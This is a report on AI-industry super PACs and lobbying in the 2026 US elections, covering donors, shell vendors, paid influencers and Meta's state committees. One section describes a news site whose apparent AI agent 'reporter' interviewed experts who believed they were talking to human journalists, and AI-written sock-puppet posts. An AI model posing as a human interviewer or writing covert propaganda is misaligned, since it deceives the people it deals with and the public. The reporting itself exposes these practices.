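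Sacks backed a separate 501(c)(4) nonprofit, Innovation Council Action, which planned to score lawmakers on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help or oppose. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reported those plans in April 2026.

### What donors pledged and what they paid

News stories have put Leading the Future's funding at between $50 million and more than $140 million, sometimes for the same months. The figures differ because some count pledges, some count the whole network and some count only the main super PAC.

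| Amount | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Planned funding announced at the launch | August 2025 |
| $50.3 million | Receipts of the super PAC alone, with interest | August 15 to December 31, 2025 |
| $125 million | Money "raised" by the whole network, according to the group | Second half of 2025 |
| $75.5 million | Receipts of the super PAC alone, with interest | August 15, 2025 to March 31, 2026 |
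| Over $140 million | Money "raised" by the whole network, according to the group | Launch to April 2026 |

Only the amounts for the super PAC itself come from federal filings. The first is from Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for the end of 2025. Its next *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), for January through March, added $25.2 million.

The network's totals probably include money promised but not yet paid. It told NOTUS it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025 and had $70 million left, which would mean it had spent $55 million. But its three super PACs had together taken in about $51 million and still held almost $50 million. Andreessen Horowitz paid another $25 million in February 2026, and the Brockmans had promised $25 million for 2026. If the network counted both sums as already raised, that would explain $50 million of the $55 million.

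The super PACs also held about $20 million less cash than the $70 million the network said it had. The network's nonprofit, Build American AI, most likely held the rest.

The named donors to the super PACs fit in a short table.

| Donor | Amount | Date | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | $25 million | August 22, 2025 | Leading the Future |
| Perplex AI Inc. | $100,000 | August 22, 2025 | Leading the Future |
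| Greg Brockman | $12.5 million | September 12, 2025 | Leading the Future |
| Anna Brockman | $12.5 million | September 12, 2025 | Leading the Future |
| Ron Conway, an early investor in many technology companies | $500,000 | October 21, 2025 | Think Big |
| Lonsdale Enterprises, the company of Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale | $250,000 | By December 31, 2025 | American Mission |
| Andreessen Horowitz | $25 million | February 11, 2026 | Leading the Future |

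These gifts add up to $75.85 million. Two-thirds came from Andreessen Horowitz and almost all the rest from the Brockmans, so the "AI industry" fund depended almost entirely on one investment firm and one married couple. Citation Needed reports a higher total, $80.8 million, apparently because it counts a $5 million transfer from Leading the Future to Think Big as new money. Its figure for the main super PAC, $75.1 million, equals what donors had given by February 11, 2026, so the committee seems to have received no sizable gifts after that date.

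Andreessen Horowitz's gifts are easy to count twice. For each gift, the filing lists one payment from the firm's management company, then attributes half to Marc Andreessen and half to Ben Horowitz. Some news stories therefore report $50 million from the firm, while others report the same money as $25 million from each founder.

The $100,000 gift is tiny by comparison, but it raises a legal question because federal contractors may not give to super PACs, and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, sells its service to federal agencies. Leading the Future named Perplexity as a donor, while its filing lists "Perplex AI Inc." The FEC has allowed gifts from contractors' affiliates that were legally separate and used their own money. The filing doesn't show how the two companies are related, whose money it was or whether Perplexity had a federal contract that August, so it can't establish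 that anyone broke the law.

### Where the money went

Leading the Future passes money to its party arms, Think Big and American Mission, rather than buying election ads under its own name. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) showed no independent expenditures by the main super PAC as of June 4, 2026. The arms always receive equal amounts. Each got $5 million on December 15, 2025, and another $5 million on February 24, 2026. In the second quarter, each received $10 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

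The main super PAC also gave $3 million to American Mission Florida, a committee for state politics, in March 2026. In October 2025 it gave $500,000 to Build American AI. NOTUS reported that gift as $5 million, ten times the amount in the filing.

Apart from the campaign against Bores, the network's largest expense was $5.2 million for Darline Graham, a Republican who lost the Senate race in South Carolina. It spent the remaining $24 million or so on 48 candidates, an average of about $500,000 each. One was Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who introduced the main House bill to preempt state safety laws. The network had spent about $259,000 to support him by late October.

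Many of these candidates were likely to win anyway. American Mission stayed out of the first round of the Republican primary for an open seat around Lubbock, Texas. Tom Sell finished first with 40 percent, more than double any rival's share, and within weeks the group had spent about $579,000 on him for the runoff. The seat is solidly Republican, so the runoff winner could expect to go to Congress.

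Experts who spoke to The Texas Tribune disagreed about what such spending achieves. Brian Roberts, who teaches government at the University of Texas at Austin, said the network was electing "kindred spirits" who already agreed with it, and that new members might have little say over policy. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, thought the money would also affect politicians who received none, because they might fear angering an industry likely to spend again. Fairshake relied on the same fear in 2024.

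In April 2026 a group of advocacy organizations asked several Democrats to refuse Leading the Future's help, citing public worries about jobs, children and the power of a few technology companies. Moffatt and Vlasto replied that they would keep judging candidates on their commitment to national rules that create jobs and protect "the safety of users, families, and communities."

By the fall the network was spending cautiously. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, compared FEC records with independent race ratings and found that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. That figure includes the rival Public First network. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centers and AI, which probably explains part of this caution. But a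 fund that wants allies in both parties also has good reason to spend early. The primary usually decides who holds a safe seat, and supporting one party's candidate in a close November race antagonizes the other party.

The network had ample money. By October 26, it had spent $7.4 million on the general election and had reported $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that its general-election spending reached about $10 million, mostly in safe seats, and that it finished with just over $20 million.

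The network's late effort for Graham came partly through a new super PAC, Building the Future, which began running ads in mid-October. It spent $2.51 million, all on her race. Transformer's figures for the PAC show no money raised or spent through September 30, so voters could not have learned from its earlier filings who was paying for the ads.

### An ad for Chris Gober

In a Republican primary in Texas, money from AI investors paid for an ad that had almost nothing to do with AI. Chris Gober, an Austin lawyer and former chief lawyer for Elon Musk's super PAC, was running for the House seat of the retiring Michael McCaul. McCaul had supported restrictions on selling AI chips to China.

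Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans had given the super PAC Leading the Future $50 million by mid-September 2025. In December it passed $5 million to American Mission, which by late February had spent about $747,000 on Gober, more than on any other congressional candidate in Texas. About $372,000 of that went to airing a single ad. American Mission accounted for almost half of all ad spending on Gober's behalf, according to the tracking firm AdImpact. He won the nomination in March.

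The ad called Gober a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior" who "knows how to win a fight." It came closest to the donors' interests when it mentioned his support for investing in Texas technology to "defeat China." The ad gave viewers little reason to look into its funding, though the law let them trace the money on the FEC's website from American Mission to one of its donors, Leading the Future, and then to that group's own donors.

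Gober's website promised to protect American innovation from Chinese spying and to support "smart investments in American AI infrastructure," so his case fits Roberts's account of a fund choosing people who already agree with it. It is unclear whether he would have lost without the money.

Other ads from the network took the same approach. One for Jessica Steinmann, who also won a Texas Republican primary, promised she would "promote and advance American innovation" and also mentioned the police and the cost of living. In New York, Think Big attacked Bores over immigration enforcement because he had once worked for Palantir, which sells software to the immigration agency ICE. Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, is one of the network's donors.

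The network's ads avoid AI because polls show that most voters are skeptical of it and don't want data centers near them. The Texas Tribune pointed out that the safety side's committees in Texas also used generic names and ran ads that didn't mention AI. No law requires a super PAC to advertise on the issue its donors care about. But a candidate's win after a campaign like this is weak evidence of what voters want done about AI.

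### Brockman, OpenAI and the second $25 million

Greg Brockman says he gave to Leading the Future in a personal capacity. That is consistent with the filings, which list payments from him and his wife but none from OpenAI. In June 2026 OpenAI wrote in a blog post that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views."

Critics have good reason to doubt that Brockman's giving was entirely separate from OpenAI. Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, took part in the talks that led to the super PAC and advised Brockman on his political spending, which Brockman has described as serving OpenAI's mission. None of this shows that OpenAI paid for the gift or directed the group. But OpenAI's president paid a third of the super PAC's cost and Lehane helped plan it, so the public will reasonably connect it with the company despite what the blog post says.

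According to the Wall Street Journal, some OpenAI employees saw the donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block AI regulation. In July a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance.

Brockman had already begun to distance himself from Leading the Future. The group had said that he and his wife would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. In February, it told the New York Times that the second half would arrive by the end of March. It did not arrive by then or in the following quarter. In a May interview, Brockman said he disagreed with some of the group's spending decisions. Ten days after OpenAI's blog post, he wrote to staff on Slack, "I feel terrible about the fact that LTF keeps reflecting on the company." He added that he and his wife had no plans to donate more "at this time."

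The public learned of this only at the end of September, when the Times obtained the message. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that a representative for the couple and Leading the Future both declined to comment to the Times. The Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which draws on internal Slack messages, also credits the employees. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a retreat after "intense backlash."

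Brockman's words show that the effect on staff mattered to him. He may also have had other motives, because the payment was already late more than two months before he wrote the message, and he had doubts about how the group used its money. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

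## Hidden payments, paid influencers and fake accounts

Leading the Future's super PACs name their donors in their filings but reveal very little about who ended up with the money. The network's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, has to disclose even less. Between April and June 2026, a watchdog group and a few reporters uncovered some of the missing information.

### Two companies with no other customers

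By the end of April 2026, Think Big and American Mission, the network's Democratic and Republican super PACs, had reported spending about $11.1 million. More than $10.5 million of it went to two companies. Think Big paid 96.8 percent of its money to Lantern Production Consultants LLC, and American Mission paid 94.4 percent to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC. On May 5, Campaign Legal Center (2026) asked the FEC to investigate both super PACs for hiding the real recipients.

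The center found that both companies had registered in Delaware on the same day, October 30, 2025, and gave mail centers in Nevada as their addresses. Neither had a website. Apart from the two super PACs, the only customer it could find for either company was American Mission Florida, a state committee that Leading the Future funds. The super PACs reported buying from them almost everything a campaign needs, including polling, television ads, direct mail, text messages and several kinds of consulting. The center argued that such new companies were unlikely to be doing all this work themselves and were probably passing the money to established firms.

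Federal law requires a super PAC to report the name and address of anyone it pays more than $200 in a year, along with the date, amount and purpose. It usually doesn't have to report whom its vendors pay in turn. That exception comes from a 1983 opinion in which the FEC said Walter Mondale's presidential campaign did not have to list its media firm's own payments. The FEC reasoned that the firm was separate from the campaign, had negotiated its contract at arm's length and expected to have other clients. In later cases, the FEC has required campaigns to name the final recipient when the vendor was not independent or merely passed the money along.

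Two cases show why the final recipient of a payment matters, since voters might have cared who was paid. Woody Jenkins, a Senate candidate in Louisiana, admitted paying a phone-bank company through his media firm because the company had ties to the white supremacist David Duke. Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign paid an Iowa state senator for his support through a consulting firm.

Vendor names also help outsiders detect illegal coordination, because a consultant who works for both a candidate and a super PAC can carry plans between them. Outsiders can also use the names to check whether the people who run a super PAC are paying their own businesses. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* reports that Leading the Future's co-leader Zac Moffatt has a senior job at the parent company of Targeted Victory, the consulting firm he co-founded. Transformer's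 *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* describes a separate nonprofit that Targeted Victory created, which then paid most of its money back to the firm. No public evidence shows that Targeted Victory received money through Lantern or Summit Ridge, but outsiders can't rule it out from the super PACs' reports.

Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests that vendors may not have wanted publicity for working against AI regulation, or may have feared angering politicians who expect consultants to serve only one party. The network's ads make the second motive plausible. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, contrasts an ad that called Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" with one that praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, for having "fought back against MAGA."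 A consultant known to have worked on both could lose clients in both parties. Still, the center was guessing about motives, and it has filed similar complaints against two political operations unrelated to AI.

Leading the Future, the main super PAC, may use the same method. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, says the super PAC hides its consultants' identities by paying them through a company called Prusik Partners LLC. The FEC complaint does not cover those payments.

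The center acknowledges that its case has a gap because public records don't show whether Lantern or Summit Ridge has officers or employees of its own. An established consultant might have set up each company for one client and done much of the work itself. The lack of outside customers counts against the super PACs under the 1983 opinion, but it doesn't prove that they controlled the companies.

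FEC commissioners have also disagreed about the rule. In an earlier complaint, the center alleged that Donald Trump's 2020 campaign had routed more than $750 million through two firms with ties to the campaign. Three commissioners voted to dismiss the complaint, partly because they thought a committee has to name later recipients only if the first is a mere conduit. The center sued over the dismissal (Campaign Legal Center, 2022), and the case was still pending when it filed its complaint about the AI super PACs.

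The FEC had too few commissioners to act on the new complaint when it arrived. It needs four to open an investigation or impose a penalty, and NOTUS reported in May that it had had fewer than that for more than a year and had a backlog of hundreds of cases. A complainant can sue the commission if it takes no action within 120 days, a period that ended in early September. The commission keeps cases confidential until it closes them, so any defense the two super PACs have filed is not public unless they release it.

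The network kept spending money, nearly all of it through Think Big and American Mission. If those two groups kept paying for ads in the same way, Lantern and Summit Ridge have received more than $30 million of the network's $37.6 million in election spending.

### Build American AI and the influencers

In October 2025, Leading the Future announced Build American AI, a group to promote national AI rules through advertising. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that the group planned to spend at least $10 million by the spring. Its director, Nathan Leamer, had been a vice president at Targeted Victory. Leading the Future reported giving the group $500,000, but its other sources of money are not public.

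By March the group was promoting a list of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the group had recruited them mainly through online ads costing between $500,000 and $600,000, or about a dollar a name. Advocacy groups often recruit this way, and the people who signed up may well have agreed with the message, but the list is poor evidence of a popular movement because its size depends on the advertising budget.

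The influencer campaign was more secretive. SM4, a marketing agency working for Build American AI, offered social media creators deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video. It also approached Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers and politics, and she wrote about the offer in WIRED on May 1. An SM4 employee told her the goal was to shift public debate subtly by presenting China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans' safety and well-being, according to the newsletter Obsolete, which quotes her article.

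The agency supplied sample scripts about China taking American jobs. One ended with "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!", according to *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter article on the campaign. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* reports that the agency also encouraged creators to talk about data privacy and national security. It sought creators with "left-leaning female lifestyle and family" audiences. To those viewers, the posts would have looked like the personal opinions of someone they followed, with no sign that a group funded by technology investors had paid for them.

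The evidence for this campaign is strong because Lorenz received the offer herself and the agency explained its purpose. The network hid only its role in paying for the videos, since Leading the Future had publicly given the same warning about China when it launched.

A Republican operative answered WIRED's questions on behalf of Build American AI. OpenAI told the magazine that it had no corporate affiliation with the nonprofit or with Leading the Future and had "not provided funding or any other support to them." In June, however, Leamer called OpenAI a funder in a text to a Transformer reporter, and the company denied it again. He may have been thinking of Greg Brockman's personal gifts to the super PAC. Nobody outside Build American AI can check OpenAI's denial against the nonprofit's donors.

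In November, another investigation, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, identified more than 80 influencers on X whom an influencer marketing company, Urban Legend, had probably paid to promote articles favorable to the AI industry. Some articles defended selling chips to China, and others attacked "AI doomers," a mocking name for people who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. Most of the posts carried no advertising label, but one had a label naming Build American AI. That label is good evidence that the nonprofit paid for at least one promotion, but it doesn't show who paid for the others. Some campaigns had ties to Innovation Council Action, the separate nonprofit that White House adviser David Sacks backed.

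### A news site without reporters

In April 2026, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, received an email from a reporter named Michael Chen. Chen asked him to comment on a Tennessee AI bill for a site called The Wire by Acutus, and offered only a written interview. Calvin forwarded the email to Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, a watchdog group that has often criticized OpenAI. In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, an article in The Midas Project's publication Model Republic, Johnston concluded that Chen was almost certainly an AI agent.

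The best evidence came from the site's own code, which anyone could read in a web browser. It included a box for questions that an "AI interviewer" should ask and a button labeled "Generate Story Draft." The site also exposed records of how it had produced each of its 94 articles. Typically, all the corrections to an article were settled within 44 seconds, and the article was published about 10 seconds later. The site published 42 articles that its automated reviewer had marked as needing revision. Johnston also ran the articles through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, and it classified only three as human work. Such programs can make mistakes, but the site's code also points to AI writing.

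At least one expert apparently gave the software an interview without realizing the interviewer wasn't a person. Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, wrote on LinkedIn that he had been pleased to share his thoughts with a site produced by "a number of independent journalists."

Johnston's case for a link to Leading the Future was much weaker and depended on several steps. He found only four posts on X that linked to the site. Patrick Hynes, president of the Republican public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written one and shared another. The site's articles often favored Novus clients, and one quoted Hynes as an outside expert. Novus listed Targeted Victory as a client, and Targeted Victory is linked to Leading the Future through Moffatt. The site's articles on AI also criticized Anthropic and the states that were regulating AI, with arguments similar to the network's.

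None of this showed that Leading the Future had paid for an article. A client list does not show what the client bought, and Targeted Victory has many clients of its own. Johnston's headline said that "OpenAI's super PAC appears to be funding it," but in the text he introduced the claim more cautiously, with "If I'm right." Landymore, of the technology site Futurism, called the links to OpenAI "circumstantial yet eyebrow-raising."

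Leading the Future's reply strengthened the evidence of a link to Acutus. The network said that it had not known about the site and did not use it, but that a vendor apparently had "without our knowledge," and that it had ended the vendor's contract. It did not name the vendor or explain what the vendor had used the site for.

About 15 percent of the site's articles, roughly 14, were about AI. Others promoted the interests of drug companies, the crypto industry, real estate groups and Republican Senate candidates. From this evidence, it seems more likely that a public relations firm ran the site for many clients, including someone working for Leading the Future, than that the network created it for itself. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reported in August that Acutus was still online but had published nothing since Johnston's article.

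### The sock puppet accounts

Johnston had also complained that an anonymous account was using AI-written posts to attack him personally. In June 2026, he and Lorenz reported on a group of anonymous accounts on X and connected two of them to Build American AI. They called the accounts sock puppets, meaning accounts whose operators pretend to be someone else.

One of the two accounts, "Doomers are dumb," mocked people who worry about AI. The other, "John Doomer" (@JonathanDoomer), pretended to be one of those people. Two weeks before an attack on the property of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, it posted a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911." It also compared Altman to a caterpillar that "murders insects." People associated with Leading the Future had blamed this kind of language from AI's critics for attacks on Altman. If Build American AI was behind the account,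 the network was producing such language itself.

The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* says almost everyone who spread the accounts' posts had ties to Leading the Future. Among them, it names Josh Vlasto, the network's other leader, and Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive. They may not have known who wrote the posts they shared. Some of the posts used pictures of people with Down syndrome to mock industry critics.

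The phrase "calls for violence" overstates the posts Lorenz and Johnston described. The rifle picture is menacing, but it isn't a call to attack anyone. The term "false flag" implies that the operators wanted the public to believe a real critic had written the posts. They may instead have meant the account as parody, since it also boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to clog their data centers' ventilation. In July a Politico profile of Vlasto and Moffatt described the account as a strawman for the arguments the network thought its opponents were making.

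Build American AI replied that the accounts were not a core part of its strategy. That reads more like an admission of some involvement than a denial. It leaves open who wrote the posts, who approved them and how much they cost.

In its June blog post, OpenAI wrote that it did not direct Leading the Future or "have visibility into their operations." Obsolete questioned whether Brockman and Chris Lehane, the OpenAI executive who helped set up the super PAC, were powerless to stop such tactics. Lehane had told WIRED that he was not involved in the group's decisions and had given it no feedback since the launch. No public evidence shows that either man knew about the accounts or the influencer deals in advance.

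### How much is proven

| Case | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to Lantern and Summit Ridge | Two super PACs paid nearly all their money to new companies with no known customers outside the network | The companies passed the money to other vendors to keep their names secret |
| Influencers | An agency working for Build American AI offered creators $5,000 a video | Build American AI paid for more of the unlabeled posts on X |
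| The Wire by Acutus | AI produced most of the articles; Leading the Future said that a vendor had apparently used the site | Novus ran the site; the network knew about it or paid for its AI articles |
| Sock puppets | The accounts published the posts; Build American AI played down their importance | Build American AI controlled the accounts and wanted to make its critics look violent |

The FEC complaint covers only the payments to Lantern and Summit Ridge, and whether they broke the law is undecided. The commission would first have to find "reason to believe" that a violation occurred, which would only open an investigation. The commission could then use subpoenas to find out where the money went.

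## Meta's super PACs in California and other states

Meta's role in its own super PACs is plainer than the backing for parts of Leading the Future's campaign, which critics had to work out. Meta pays for its PACs from its corporate treasury and named the first one Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across (Meta) California. Two of its vice presidents for public policy, Brian Rice and Greg Maurer, are that committee's principal officers, according to Washington Examiner's *Meta launches super PAC focused on AI-friendly candidates*. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) notes that Silicon Valley's political money used to come mainly from individual donations. Crypto companies had already pooled corporate money in Fairshake, but Meta set up its own committees.

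Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, owns about 13 percent of the company but controls about 60 percent of the votes because most of his shares carry ten votes each. Other shareholders therefore can't outvote him if they dislike the company's election spending. The $65 million Meta put into its committees is also a small sum for the company, equal to about three hours of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

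### Four committees and $65 million

Piedmont Exedra's *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026) reported in March that California lawmakers had considered more than 50 bills to regulate AI since their session began in December 2024. It also reported that Meta transferred $20 million to its California committee in July 2025. SB 53 was before the legislature at the time. Meta had lobbied against the bill, TechBriefly (2025) noted when the committee became public in August.

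In September 2025 Meta launched the American Technology Excellence Project, which supports candidates of both parties for state office around the country. Two outside consultants, the Republican operative Brian Baker and the Democratic firm Hilltop Public Solutions, run this one, according to Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* (2025). Two smaller committees followed, one for Democrats in Illinois and one for Republicans in Texas. Meta states on its political engagement page that all four committees support candidates for state office, although Common Dreams described the targets of the two smaller ones as congressional races.

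AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026) reported in February that the first two committees had received $65 million. Later stories give the same total for all four. Both can be true if the American Technology Excellence Project funded the smaller committees. ProPublica, which collects political groups' IRS filings, lists the project as having given $6 million to other groups.

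| Committee | Where it works | Received | Refunded to Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across (Meta) California | California | $20 million | $3 million |
| American Technology Excellence Project | Several states, both parties | $45 million | $22 million |
| Making Our Tomorrow | Illinois, Democrats | Probably part of the $45 million | None reported |
| Forge the Future Project | Texas, Republicans | Probably part of the $45 million | None reported |

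The committees were slow to spend. The Texas Tribune reported that by April 2026 a Meta-backed committee had put more than $1.2 million into Texas primaries, including races for comptroller and the legislature. Around mid-2026, an anonymous online tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, counted only $1.9 million in spending by all four committees combined and described the two largest as dormant.

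Meta's two largest committees later refunded $25 million to the company in July and August, according to a New York Times report cited in *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026). A spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" and declined to say why they were made. Brockman was backing away from Leading the Future at about the same time, but no public evidence shows that Meta had similar reasons. Meta may have found too few races worth entering.

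Because of the refunds, the committees can have spent at most $40 million of Meta's original $65 million. The final total is still unknown, partly because California committees don't have to report on the last weeks of the campaign until about the end of January 2027.

### Why a state seat is cheap

*Tech giants are spending* reports that in August 2025 Meta also gave $150,000 to the California Democratic Party and up to $5,900 each to 20 members of the legislature. A donor may give a legislative candidate no more than $5,900 per election, so those 20 gifts came to at most $118,000. Independent expenditures have no such limit, and Meta had just put about 170 times that total into its committee.

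Legislative races are small enough for that kind of money to matter. *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026) puts spending on them at more than $128 million by October 29, 2026, up from nearly $100 million in 2024 and $74.2 million in 2022. These figures appear to cover outside groups only. The 2026 total averages about $1.3 million for each of the 80 Assembly and 20 Senate seats on the ballot, although groups concentrate on a few races and ignore many others. According to the Phoenix Project, a blog critical of technology money in California politics, a million dollars barely registers in a race for governor but "makes waves" locally. Meta's California committee spent about $1.2 million to support Xavier Becerra, the Democratic nominee for governor, a sum that could have dominated many Assembly races.

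Late advertising is especially hard for an opponent to answer. Suppose a district has 50,000 households with likely primary voters, and a mailer costs 80 cents to print and send. Mailing every household once costs $40,000, so a committee with $300,000 can do it seven times in the last weeks. To match that spending, the other candidate would need 51 new donors who each give the legal maximum, early enough to design, print and mail a reply. Most voters know little about Assembly candidates, so much of what they learn may come from the mailers.

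A few seats can also change what becomes law. A bill normally needs 41 votes in the Assembly and 21 in the Senate. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of both chambers, so the outcome of a disputed technology bill often depends on whether moderates or progressives hold the safe Democratic seats. A company can therefore gain influence by helping moderates beat progressives, even if the balance between the parties stays the same.

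### The race in Assembly District 67

This district covers parts of Orange and Los Angeles counties. In April 2026 Ada Briceño, a labor leader and former hotel worker, looked well placed to finish in the top two of the June primary and advance to the November election. She had endorsements from the state Democratic Party, the Working Families Party and Senator Bernie Sanders. Internal polling showed her solidly ahead of her nearest Democratic rival, Cerritos city council member Mark Pulido, according to Wolffe (2026), in *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races*.

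Between April 9 and June 2, outside groups spent $9.2 million attacking Briceño and promoting Pulido. Most of it came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen. Pulido's own campaign spent about $600,000, roughly one-fifteenth as much. Two local card rooms spent $500,000 supporting Briceño. Pulido advanced from the primary and won the seat in November.

Briceño told Wolffe that Pulido "absolutely" owed his place on the November ballot to that spending. The sums make her explanation plausible, though the poll showing her ahead was internal, and a losing candidate has reason to blame money. The race provides much less evidence about AI. Airbnb competes with hotels, and hotel workers' unions have often backed limits on short-term rentals, so Airbnb had its own reason to oppose a hotel workers' advocate. Wolffe's $9.2 million total combines several donors and doesn't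 show how much came from Meta.

### Who else was spending, and who won

Meta also worked through California Leads, a committee it funds with Google. The committee began with more than $10 million from the two companies and Ron Conway's venture capital firm. Conway also gave to the Leading the Future network. Simple News Channel's *‘Woke up the sleeping giant’* (2026) reports that political operatives run the committee, including Nathan Click, a longtime adviser to Governor Newsom. The committee claims the companies have no part in choosing candidates or strategy. If so, Meta has less control over California Leads than over the committee its own executives run, but it still chose to pay people whose preferences it could predict.

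California Leads spent $17 million supporting moderate Democrats against more left-leaning ones, according to Wolffe. Grow California, the largest technology committee, spent $24 million for the same purpose and was funded mainly by Larsen and the venture capitalist Tim Draper. The two committees accounted for 30 percent of independent expenditures on the state's legislative races. Silicon Valley companies and investors spent at least $50 million on these races. Meta was therefore one of the biggest technology donors in the state.

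Other technology donors had other aims. Larsen says he started his committee before a wealth tax was proposed, though he called the proposal a "gift" to his recruiting because it "woke up the sleeping giant." In New York, he launched a super PAC that spent nearly $2 million supporting Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, whom Leading the Future was trying to defeat. His millions in California therefore can't be counted as money against AI safety regulation just because they came from a technology donor and favored moderates.

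Observers first thought the technology industry had wasted its money. Two days after the June primary, with ballots still uncounted, the columnist Erika D. Smith declared Big Tech the loser in *Tech Bet Big on California* (2026). The Phoenix Project, which is critical of the industry, judged California Leads and Grow California the most successful of the technology-backed groups in the same primary. The level of the races may explain the difference, since the Phoenix Project thought these donors did better in local contests than in bigger ones.

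November's results support the Phoenix Project's view. In *Big Tech spending reshapes California Legislature in 2026 election*, Wolffe (2026) found that at least nine Democrats with business backing won seats, as did almost all the candidates favored by the new technology-funded super PACs. One winner was Annalisa Perea, a Fresno city council member who had help from a Meta-funded committee, according to Wolffe. Political analysts told KQED (*Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins*) that the committees mostly won by supporting Democrats in safe districts, where the spending was most likely to matter in the June primary.

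Money didn't always decide the outcome. In Assembly District 12, north of San Francisco, a super PAC funded by two Silicon Valley billionaires, not by Meta, spent nearly $4 million supporting the Democratic opponent of Jackie Elward, a progressive with union backing. Elward made the outside money a theme of her campaign and won. The race shows that voters can turn against a candidate's backers once the spending becomes an issue.

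### What the filings reveal

California generally requires a committee's ads to name its three largest donors of $50,000 or more, while federal law requires a super PAC's ads to name only the super PAC. A California voter can therefore learn who paid for a mailer by reading its small print, without looking up a filing.

Disclosure reveals less when a committee has several donors and supports many candidates. California's campaign finance regulator, the Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC), publishes lists of top donors for each contest, but FPPC's *June 2026 Primary Election* explains that the lists draw on reports from "primarily formed" committees, which exist to support or oppose a particular candidate or measure. A committee active in many districts normally doesn't appear on those lists. Its own filings show what Meta gave it and what it spent on each race, but they can't show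 how much of Meta's money went to Pulido, because the donors' money is pooled in one account.

Meta's political spending is harder to trace outside California. Its committees support state candidates and so don't report to the FEC, and their records are spread across state agencies and the IRS. Names like Making Our Tomorrow also don't identify the donor. The refunds, which were more than a third of everything Meta had put in, weren't in the news until October 16, the day after quarterly reports to the IRS were due.

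### Zuckerberg's control and Meta's defense

The sharpest early criticism concerned Zuckerberg personally. In September 2025, Tina Nguyen pointed out in *Meta Creates California Super PAC to Influence AI Industry Politics* that his complete control of Meta lets him direct the company's money into campaigns, and warned that Meta could use its influence to disadvantage rival AI companies. Campaign finance experts said the super PAC worked like his personal political vehicle, according to Particle.news' *Meta’s California Super PAC Poised for Massive Independent Spending Under Zuckerberg’s Control*.

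Meta's written policy partly addresses this concern. The company says that its head of global policy oversees political spending, that a board committee of independent directors supervises its contributions policy, and that executives' personal preferences play no role. But Zuckerberg's votes decide who sits on the board, so those directors are a weak check on him. His own interests in California also overlap with the company's. *Zuckerberg strikes deal with Meta's board to stay in California* (Barrett, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the board agreed to create non-voting shares that could help him pay a proposed state tax on billionaires. Such shares would let him raise the money without giving up votes.

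The warning about rivals is harder to assess, but Meta's policy page has an example of how it might come true. Meta wants laws that require app stores to check users' ages and get parents' consent. Apple and Google run the main app stores, so such a law would move work and legal risk from Meta to two competitors. But Google and Meta both fund California Leads, which suggests they want many of the same people elected.

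Critics of the industry's overall spending say that technology companies are trying to buy the legislature. *Tech billionaires are spending millions to reshape California’s Legislature* (2026), a guest commentary in CalMatters, accuses the donors of using their new wealth to handpick legislators. Catherine Bracy, whose nonprofit TechEquity favors AI regulation, said companies have to spend this much because "they're on the wrong side of history." Her group spent nearly $200,000 on state advocacy in 2025, while large technology companies spent $39 million on California politics that year, according to CalMatters. The industry replies that it is advocating for itself like any other interest group. It has a point about scale, since Johnson and Kimelman put technology's share of contributions to outside groups in legislative races at 20 percent or more, which means most of the money comes from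 other donors.

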